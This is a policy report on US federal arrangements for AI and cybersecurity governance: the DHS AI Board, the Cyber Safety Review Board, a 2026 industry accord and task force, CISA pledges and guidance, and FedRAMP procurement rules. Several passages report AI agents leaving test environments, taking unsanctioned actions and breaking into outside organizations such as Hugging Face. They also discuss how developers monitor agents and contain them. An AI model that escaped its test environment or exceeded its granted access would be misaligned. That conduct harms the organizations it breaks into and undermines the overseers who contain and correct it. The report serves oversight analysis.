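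These were sensible requests. A developer that followed them would have tested its model's hacking ability before the model reached a water utility, and might have let an outsider check the result. But the recommendations were voluntary, as InformationWeek's *DHS Releases Secure AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) notes, and even companies with a seat on the Board could ignore them. The Board could only advise the Secretary, who had no statutory power to impose its advice on developers.

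Like CISA's pandemic guidelines, the framework could have gained force later if other authorities had adopted it, or if courts had used it to judge whether a company had been negligent. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it more targeted and practical than earlier federal documents on AI, and those qualities would have made it easier to adopt. But DHS published it only 67 days before the administration changed.

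### Whether the regulated should advise the regulator

Some experts criticized the Board's composition because they saw conflicts of interest, according to a short summary in Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*. Developers would advise the government on what to ask of developers, and would probably prefer requests they already met.

DHS had accepted this conflict openly. Under the founding notice, members served as representatives, who speak for their organizations, rather than as "special government employees", the usual status of outside experts who advise an agency in their own right. Federal conflict-of-interest law limits special government employees' work on matters that affect their own finances, but it does not apply to representatives. Sam Altman could therefore lawfully advise DHS on a recommendation that would cost OpenAI money.

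The case for the Board is that agreement on roles had to come before rules. When a utility buys an AI service, the developer, the cloud provider and the utility can each assume that one of the others has tested it for the job. A regulator that does not know which of them can run a given test is likely to write a bad rule, as TSA did for pipelines in July 2021. The companies had to be on the Board because only they had much of this knowledge.

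This is a persuasive defense of the Board's first product. Industry involvement is not a fatal flaw in itself either, since electricity companies help draft the grid's cybersecurity standards. But FERC, a regulator, can enforce those standards, whereas DHS had no such power over AI developers. The conflict of interest probably did less harm than the critics feared, because the Board had no rules to weaken. A greater problem was that nobody could make the roles the members agreed on mandatory. DHS could still have set target dates or kept a public list of companies that had adopted the framework, but it does not seem to have done either.

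### How the Board ended

The Board lost its members and one of its two legal foundations on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The same day, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (quoted in The Hacker News, *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships*, 2025).

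Neither step abolished the Board, which still had its basis in the Homeland Security Act. On January 29, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, urged DHS to reinstate the dismissed advisers or replace them quickly. His letter still listed the Board among active committees (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). Trump had also directed a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order, in a further order published on January 31 (Federal Register, 2025).

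The Board legally ended on March 7, 2025. DHS terminated it and seven other bodies, including CIPAC, the council that had let officials and infrastructure companies talk in private. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on March 13. It followed a February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to AI.

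*Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quotes DHS as saying that each of the eight had "fulfilled its purpose". That is hard to believe of the AI Board, which had published its first framework less than four months earlier. But the Secretary did not need a better reason, because the board depended on a president's order and a Secretary's discretion, and their successors could end it within weeks. Congress had created many of the department's other advisory committees by statute, and DHS could not have closed those with a notice.

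### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Huffman's memo also removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents and published its conclusions, somewhat as federal investigators do after a plane crash. Biden had called for the board in a 2021 order, and DHS set it up in 2022. Its members came from agencies such as the FBI and CISA and from companies such as Google.

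In its best-known report, published in 2024, the review board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in by hackers based in China. The report showed that a body without the power to subpoena documents or witnesses could publicly embarrass one of the world's largest companies. But Microsoft cooperated with the review, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

In January 2025 the review board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, when the Trump administration dismissed all its members. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, feared the dismissals would delay the investigation. In the same article, the committee's Republican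 chairman, Mark Green, said the new leadership should be free to appoint other people or decide whether such a board was the best way to investigate break-ins at all. Green's argument would have justified replacing the members after they finished the investigation, but it was a weaker reason for removing all of them during it.

The March notice did not include the review board, so DHS seems to have kept the board but left it without members. No report on Salt Typhoon appears to have followed.

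A body of this kind would have been well suited to reviewing the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers and asked them to examine only one week of events. An independent board could have decided to look at May and June as well, although without a subpoena it could not have made OpenAI produce the records. OpenAI might also reasonably have objected to handing logs to a board that included an executive from Google, a direct competitor.

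A 2026 bill would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December. Such a body would improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board only if it could demand evidence and had enough technical staff to understand that evidence. Its basis in statute would also matter, because a new administration could not close it with a memo. In January 2025, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, similarly urged Congress to write the review board into law and make it independent of DHS.

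### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. All except Meta and xAI had been represented on the DHS Board, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign.

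The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes its four commitments:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
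3. An independent external auditor to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The first commitment deals directly with loss of control, which was peripheral to the DHS Board's subject. It also applies during training, when a model may be at its least predictable and no customer is using it. The other three are modeled on how companies check their financial accounts, where an outside auditor checks the work of an internal team and a board committee oversees the auditor.

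In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June 2026, but staff let the test continue. An internal team with no stake in finishing the test might have stopped it. An auditor would more likely have found the weakness months before or after, because auditors examine whether a company's controls work in general and are not there when an alarm goes off.

The Accord does not bind the signers. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring compare the Accord to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The Accord did not replace the voluntary review of models that Trump had ordered in June 2026. A signer that publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor might face a claim of deceiving its customers, but that would be difficult to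 prove because the Accord is one page of general promises.

The lawyers also point out that the signers' promise to meet regularly and establish standards may violate antitrust law, because it could involve competitors agreeing on how to develop their products. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agency that set the standards itself would largely remove that risk, but no agency has clear authority to do so. Some states have gone further than the federal government. Crowell & Moring note that several require safety plans or incident reports from developers and that Illinois requires safety audits, so state law may require a signer to do some of what it promised voluntarily in Washington.

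### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs from the reported charter: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.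 The Force consults developers but, unlike the DHS Board, has no current AI executives among its reported members.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. Its report to the president is due 120 days after that, which would be around February 12, 2027. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force is also looking at dangers to particular industries and services, including energy, finance, transportation, agriculture and the water supply. These overlap heavily with the 16 sectors, but DHS is only one of several departments the Force coordinates with.

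The most important question in the reported charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a law could cover near misses and what a developer's model does to others, which CIRCIA's pending duty would not. The wording would matter a lot, because "attempts to bypass safeguards" could mean users trying to trick a chatbot, which happens constantly, or a model trying to get out of its test environment, which is rarer and far more worrying. If the law required reports of both, the volume of the first kind would make the second hard to find.

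The Force asked for reports before reaching its own answer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Despite this wording, the Force cannot fine a laboratory that does not report. Only Congress could create the general duty that the charter describes.

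Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The fate of the DHS Board supports her criticism, because another president could close the Force just as easily. Clayton has said he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But those agencies don't rely on dialogue alone. Banks talk candidly with Federal Reserve examiners partly because the examiners can demand their records and the Federal Reserve can penalize them.

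### The December meeting

On December 3, 2026, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates for parts of the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of its AI business xAI, gives these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
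| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than the DHS framework was. By early January 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the milestones are modest. A company can hire an auditor in December and not receive a finding for many months, and no date is set for publishing it. The commitment on board committees is only an aim. The statement mentioned no consequence for missing a date, though a president who has publicly praised the signers can pressure them in other ways, including through the government's large purchases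 of AI.

### How the four arrangements compare

| | DHS AI Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Executives, officials, civil rights leaders and researchers | Officials and private security experts | Six technology companies | Senior officials, with some outside participants |
| Legal basis | Executive order and Homeland Security Act | Executive order | None; a signed pledge | President's announcement and a charter |
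| Main output | Voluntary framework for five groups | Public reports on major incidents | Promises of controls, audits and board oversight | Report to the president, due in early 2027 |
| Power over a developer | None | None; no subpoena | None | None of its own |
| Status in December 2026 | Ended March 7, 2025 | No known members since January 2025 | First milestones due December 31 | At work |

The Force differs from the others because some of its members hold compulsory powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court to enforce the demand. If a developer's model were inside a water utility and the developer refused to share its logs, the Force could not compel their release. The FTC might be able to, if it could connect the break-in to a misleading safety promise or to careless security that harmed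 consumers. But it would first have to open an investigation, serve the demand and possibly go to court, so the logs would probably arrive long after the utility had dealt with the intruder.

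## Secure by Design pledges and joint AI security guidelines

CISA cannot order a private company to sell safer products, so it asks companies for public promises and gives them written advice. The best-known promise is the Secure by Design pledge, which software companies have been signing since May 2024. CISA writes its AI advice as joint guidelines with the National Security Agency (NSA), other federal agencies and allied governments. Most of these guidelines are about protecting AI systems from attackers. In October 2026 the agencies also published advice on AI agents that escape from a developer's own tests.

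### Seven goals and a one-year term

Software makers often leave security to their customers, for example by charging extra for the logs that would reveal a break-in. "Secure by design" means the maker does more of this work itself. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets seven goals based on this idea for business software, including cloud services. It does not cover consumer or physical products.

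| Goal | What a signer works toward |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using it, for instance because it is on by default |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that ship with a password every copy shares |
| Classes of vulnerability | A large reduction in at least one common type of flaw |
| Security patches | Easier or automatic installation by customers |
| Disclosure policy | A published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats |
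| Vulnerability records | Prompt, complete entries in the public catalog of software flaws |
| Evidence of intrusions | Logs that let customers see what an intruder did |

Signers promise a "good-faith effort" toward these goals over the following year. A company that makes measurable progress on a goal should publicly explain that progress within the year. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to share what it tried and what obstacles it met. Signers choose their own measures and can start with a few products and publish a schedule for the rest. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor verifies that signers keep it.

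The pledge's goals deal with attackers who steal customers' passwords or exploit product flaws. None covers how an AI model behaves. The logging goal is probably the most useful for AI. If a water utility rented an AI agent from a developer that had signed the pledge, the developer would have promised to work toward giving the utility records of sign-ins, changed settings and access to data. Those records could help show what the agent had done, but they would not help the utility if someone else's model were used to break into its systems.

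### Who signed, and whether their products changed

The pledge began with 68 signers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge*. Google is the clearest example of a frontier AI developer among them. None of the other early signers named in the article has AI models as its main business, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI joined later. The pledge had nearly 160 signers by July 2024, according to CyberMaterial's *Nearly 160 Firms Join CISA’s Security Pledge* (2024), and CISA now refers to "hundreds" of companies.

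It is hard to tell how much signing the pledge changed. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security-testing company Bugcrowd, considered its impact limited after six months because some signers had not been open about their progress. But in *Secure by Design from Pledge to Practice*, Ellis credited Google, Tenable and Trend Micro with sharing what they had achieved. Another signer, the security company Sophos, published an update on each goal, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*.

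These reports show that some signers did relevant work, but not that the pledge caused it, because security companies had good commercial reasons to do the same things anyway. The companies that publish are also likely to be those with good results. Outsiders cannot easily compare signers, since each chooses its own measures and some obvious measures are misleading. For example, CISA warns that a company doing well on a class of flaws may list more of them in the public catalog for a while, because it is finding and disclosing them.

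Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the senior advisers who led the Secure by Design work, announced their resignations in April 2025, a few weeks before the first signers' year ended. CISA could still have collected the results and named the companies that had reported nothing, but it does not seem to have published any such assessment. The pledge remains on CISA's website, with an invitation to join by email.

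Companies still make promises of this kind when the request suits them. On December 2, 2026, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, jointly supported federal guidance on adopting encryption that future quantum computers should not be able to break, The Blaze reported. That commitment helps protect data from outsiders but does not affect what the companies' models do.

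### Joint guidelines from 2023 to May 2026

CISA and its partners have published AI security guidelines at least once a year since 2023. The main ones before October 2026 were these:

| Date | Guidelines | Mainly written for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Companies that build AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Defense contractors and operators of national security systems |
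| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Organizations that train or operate AI |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Infrastructure operators |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* | Organizations that use AI agents |

CISA wrote the 2023 guidelines with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from more than a dozen other countries endorsed them. They cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Under the guidelines, developers should, for example, protect their model weights and test a model's security before releasing it. Because so many governments endorsed them, a developer that sells in several countries gets one set of advice.

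The NSA's AI security center published the 2024 guidelines with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies. They are for organizations that run AI systems someone else built, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published advice on securing the data that goes into a model during training and use. An attacker who can alter training data may be able to change how the model behaves later.

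The December 2025 principles bear most directly on the water utility because they concern AI that helps run physical equipment. Under them, operators should decide whether AI suits the task and keep people responsible for safety. An operator that followed them would be better able to run its plant by hand if an AI system failed. The May 2026 guidelines cover AI agents more generally. CISA (2026) lists agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as partners, and the NSA urged organizations that use agents, including those in the defense sector, to adopt the recommended protections.

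The NSA and allied agencies have also issued advice on AI supply chains, which include the outside data, models and software that AI systems depend on. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies ask organizations to keep a plan for responding to supply chain incidents.

After 2023, most of this advice was for organizations that use AI. That focus made sense while the main worry was that a hospital or utility would connect a poorly secured model to an important system. But the advice did not cover a developer whose unreleased model gets onto the internet by itself.

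### The October 2026 guidance on AI agents in testing

On October 16, 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while a developer trains or tests AI agents. Several developers had disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and broken into real organizations.

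The guidance defines a new kind of event, an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes this from an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, with or without hacking. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery without permission would count.

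This describes loss of control better than the categories in DHS's 2024 guidelines do. Unlike the proposed CIRCIA rule, the guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

In general terms, the guidance asks developers to do the following:

- **Before a test:** give agents only the access they need, assess the risks, and have independent external auditors examine the controls.
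- **During a test:** monitor agents in several ways, and keep the monitoring out of their reach.
- **After an incident:** stop the affected agents, preserve the evidence, and confirm that the controls work before restarting.
- **Throughout:** meet any legal reporting duties, notify organizations that an agent has harmed, and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near misses.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says a developer should start or resume a training run or test only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. If OpenAI had needed an executive's approval to restart its hacking tests before the Hugging Face breach, the executive might have asked more questions, but she could have judged only the risks that staff knew about and reported to her.

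Following all of this guidance would take developers money and time. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Yet Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers were relying almost entirely on such monitoring, because agents produce more data than people can read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research groups, including METR, for outside reviews. The guidance cannot settle that dispute, because a developer that follows it still picks its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

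### Gaps in the October guidance

The guidance's definition of a control incident excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page. This keeps control incidents separate from attacks, which existing cybersecurity advice already covers. The distinction could be hard to apply, because a developer may need days to learn whether an agent was tricked or acted on its own, and has to respond in the meantime.

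A second criticism comes from the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to watch their own systems more closely, but his criticism is reasonable because the guidance asks developers to notify victims, which they can do only after noticing the problem. By his account, OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another.

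CAISSI also may not be able to do much with the reports it receives. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over the center's findings, while others thought the change could bring the center more attention and money.

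The government will probably follow these practices with more guidance. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cyber incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Many companies already organize their security work around that guide, so the revision could affect many more companies than the few that train frontier models.

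### How voluntary guidance can gain legal force

Others can attach consequences to ignoring a voluntary guideline through contracts and insurance, negligence lawsuits, cases about false claims, and new rules. All four have happened at least in part in ordinary cybersecurity. In early December 2026, the October practices were less than two months old, too new for most of this to have happened.

Contracts are the quickest route. A bank that buys an AI service could require the developer to report every control incident, and the two could use the government's definition rather than negotiate their own. A developer that failed to report an incident would then be in breach. National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts and insurance questionnaires. Existing contracts seem weak on incident reporting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports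 that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. It is unclear whether any private contract already cites the October practices, since companies rarely publish their contracts.

Insurers have already enforced one of the pledge's goals, the use of multi-factor authentication, though not the pledge itself. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company, alleging that it had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication when it applied for coverage. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. No law had required the company to use multi-factor authentication, but it lost its insurance over its answer. An insurer could similarly ask a frontier developer whether executives approve high-risk tests.

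In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Voluntary standards can serve as evidence of what reasonable care involves, although following or ignoring one does not usually decide the case. Courts can also find that an industry's usual practice is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them.

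If a developer's model damaged a water utility, the utility's lawyers could argue in court that the developer should have followed the October practices. The developer would answer that the practices are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance. It might also argue that it owed no duty to a utility it had never dealt with, and many states limit claims for purely financial losses. For the summer's incidents, it could simply answer that the practices did not yet exist. It is unclear whether any court has relied on the older AI guidelines, and very unlikely that any has yet relied on the October practices.

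Lawsuits of this kind could also make companies less open. National Law Review advises developers to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential. That is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but the security guidance was meant to get developers to share those findings with each other and the government.

A company that claims to follow a guideline risks being sued if the claim is misleading. The software company SolarWinds stated on its website that it followed NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, and it made more specific claims about its security. After Russian hackers used its software to enter federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued it for misleading investors. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let fraud claims over the website statement proceed. The commission dropped the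 case in November 2025, so no court reached a final judgment on the statement.

The Secure by Design pledge would be a difficult basis for a similar case, because a signer promises only to make an effort. A signer's progress report carries more legal risk, because it can contain facts that someone can check, as when a company says it has turned on multi-factor authentication for every administrator. This gives cautious companies a reason to publish vague reports, or none. It is unclear whether anyone has brought a legal claim over the pledge.

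A government can also write voluntary standards into law. TSA did this in a limited way in 2021, when it ordered pipeline operators to compare their practices with its earlier voluntary guidelines. Ohio has instead encouraged compliance since 2018 by giving companies sued over a data breach a legal defense if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's.

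California's 2025 law on frontier AI models requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer can probably comply without adopting the October practices, but it may have to explain publicly how it treats such documents. No federal rule appears to have made any of the joint AI guidelines binding on developers, and the agencies that wrote the October practices lack the authority to do so themselves. The government can still set conditions on what it buys, for instance by asking software vendors to attest to their security practices.

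### Legal protection for companies that share information

Both the pledge and the October practices depend on companies telling others about their problems. CISA prepared for this in January 2025 with a 33-page playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, written after two practice exercises. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes a checklist that covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected.

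If a company shares such details, a customer could use them in a lawsuit, a journalist could request them from the government, and a regulator could use them to penalize the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by limiting liability for sharing, exempting shared information from public records requests, and restricting regulators' use of it. It also protects competitors from antitrust claims when they exchange warnings. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that sharing does not waive legal privilege.

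Congress gave the act a ten-year life, then let it lapse twice:

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force, under the law that ended a government shutdown |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to December 11, 2026 | In force, under two further extensions |

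Companies could still share information during the lapses, but they could no longer rely on the act's protections, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* points out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that the short extensions also make it hard for companies to plan. A developer deciding in early December whether to join a sharing arrangement would not know if the protection would last two more weeks.

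President Trump signed the latest extension on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending law. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk. The Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version, by a vote of 50 to 46. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final defense bill late in the year.

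Even a permanent act would fit AI control incidents poorly. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can describe a security flaw or a way around a security control, so the act would probably protect a developer's report that its agent had exploited a flaw in a server. It is much less likely to protect a report that an agent had misused access its developer gave it, for example to make a payment. Under the October practices, developers' voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. The explanation, which may be the part other developers most need, least resembles a threat indicator.

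The act's liability protection for sharing information with the government generally depends on sending it through DHS, but the October practices direct voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA. A careful lawyer might tell a developer to send less, or to send it to CISA first.

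## Reaching AI vendors through federal network rules, FedRAMP and procurement

An agency can make good security a condition of buying from a frontier developer, and the government decides what runs on its own networks. These powers give the government no leverage over a developer that sells nothing to it, and little over one whose federal sales are a small part of its business.

### How FISMA reaches a vendor

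FISMA, the law on federal information security, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including on systems that a contractor runs for it. The contractor has no direct duty under the act. Its duties arise in three steps:

1. The agency must meet security standards that NIST writes.
2. Before the agency uses a system, one of its senior officials must review the evidence of its security and formally accept the remaining risk. This decision is the "authorization to operate".
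3. The agency puts its conditions into the contract, so a vendor that breaks them can lose the business or face a claim for damages.

Under FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, a cloud service goes through one assessment that every agency can use. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate unless they can show a need for more. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service.

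### Selling a hosted model to a civilian agency

Suppose the Department of the Interior wants a frontier developer's hosted model to summarize public comments on land-use plans. The department first rates the potential harm from a breach as low, moderate or high. Some comments include people's home addresses, so it might choose moderate.

FedRAMP's older route requires a service at the moderate level to satisfy 323 security controls, which cover areas such as encryption, staff access, backups and logs. The developer documents how it meets them and pays an accredited outside assessor to test whether it does. FedRAMP reviews the results and lists the service. An official at the department then reads the same file and signs the authorization.

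The developer's duties continue after the sale. It must scan its systems every month, report the flaws it finds, and fix serious ones within 30 days. The assessor reviews the service again every year. The developer must also tell its federal customers about significant changes to the service. It is less clear when a new version of the model counts as a significant change, though it could affect the department's work far more than a new data center would.

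FedRAMP has long required vendors to report a security incident to CISA and the affected agencies within one hour of identifying it. The proposed CIRCIA rule would allow 72 hours. If the developer keeps missing its deadlines, FedRAMP can demand a corrective plan, then suspend the authorization, and finally revoke it. The department's own official can also withdraw permission at any time, without waiting for FedRAMP. The developer would lose its federal customers but could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

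### What the assessment leaves out

An assessor examines only the systems inside the service's "boundary", which roughly covers those that handle federal data or could affect its security. Most of what worries people about frontier AI can fall outside that boundary.

| Part of the developer's business | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Servers that answer the department's questions | Yes |
| The copy of the model weights on those servers | Yes |
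| Copies of the same weights in a research cluster | Usually not |
| Training of the next model | Usually not |
| Employees' own use of an unreleased model | No |
| The chatbot the developer sells to the public | Only if it shares systems with the federal service |

This boundary makes sense for protecting federal data. The department needs to know that nobody can read or alter its files without permission, and a training run outside the boundary does not threaten them. But a thief who wants the model's weights can steal whichever copy is least protected, including one outside the boundary.

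The controls also deal mainly with who can access a system and what happens to its data. A model with a strong tendency to exceed its instructions could still pass, as long as its servers were secure.

OpenAI announced on April 27, 2026 that FedRAMP had authorized ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, the service through which other software uses its models, at the moderate level (OpenAI, 2026). The agent behavior that led to the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's research systems the next month, but the company does not appear to have lost its authorization. The research systems were probably outside the authorization boundary, in which case the assessor had no reason to look at them.

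### The fast route for AI services

The older FedRAMP process often took more than a year, and a vendor normally needed an agency to sponsor its application. While OpenAI and Anthropic waited for their own approval, they sold to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In August 2025 both companies also offered agencies their models for $1 for a year, but FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* noted that these deals alone were not enough to allow widespread use.

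FedRAMP was already testing a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and less on long written documents. On August 25, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers would go to the front of the line. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer the security and management features that large organizations need;
- have shown demand within the government;
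- be available on GSA's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on FedRAMP's priority list, with a target of early November for a low-level authorization. That target slipped, and at the end of December GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) projected the first three low-level approvals for January 2026. It also confirmed that 20x would end the need for an agency sponsor. OpenAI's moderate-level authorization came eight months after the priority route opened, which is quick by FedRAMP's standards.

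Among frontier developers, OpenAI has its own FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic's Claude received clearance in June 2025 for work at FedRAMP's high level on partners' cloud platforms. Google sells Gemini through its own cloud, which has held a high-level authorization for years. It is unclear whether xAI or Meta has an authorization for its models, though an agency can run Meta's published weights on a cloud that is already authorized.

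The government gave up some influence over developers by speeding up FedRAMP authorization. A developer that wants federal customers will accept more conditions before winning them than afterward, and FedRAMP could have asked for evidence about the model's behavior as well as its servers. But such tests would have slowed the process again, and FedRAMP's staff are experts in cloud security, not AI.

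### The software attestation

For a short time, the government also asked vendors how they made their software. The requirement came from Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021 after the SolarWinds break-in. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to secure development practices. The White House approved a standard attestation form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

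A company's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. The signer attested that the company:

- built its software in secure environments, which it kept separate, monitored and protected;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy;
- kept records of where its own and outside components came from;
- used automated tools or similar methods to look for security flaws.

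The first item reached further into a developer's operations than FedRAMP usually does, because it covered where the company made its product. It is debatable whether a model-training cluster counts as an environment for "building software". If it does, a developer that let its test agents share a package server with its researchers might have had trouble signing.

Knowingly making a false statement on the form was a federal crime. The company could also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that obtains payment by deception. Prosecutors use the act in cybersecurity cases. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies machines with insecure software, and the government did not have to show that anyone had hacked the machines.

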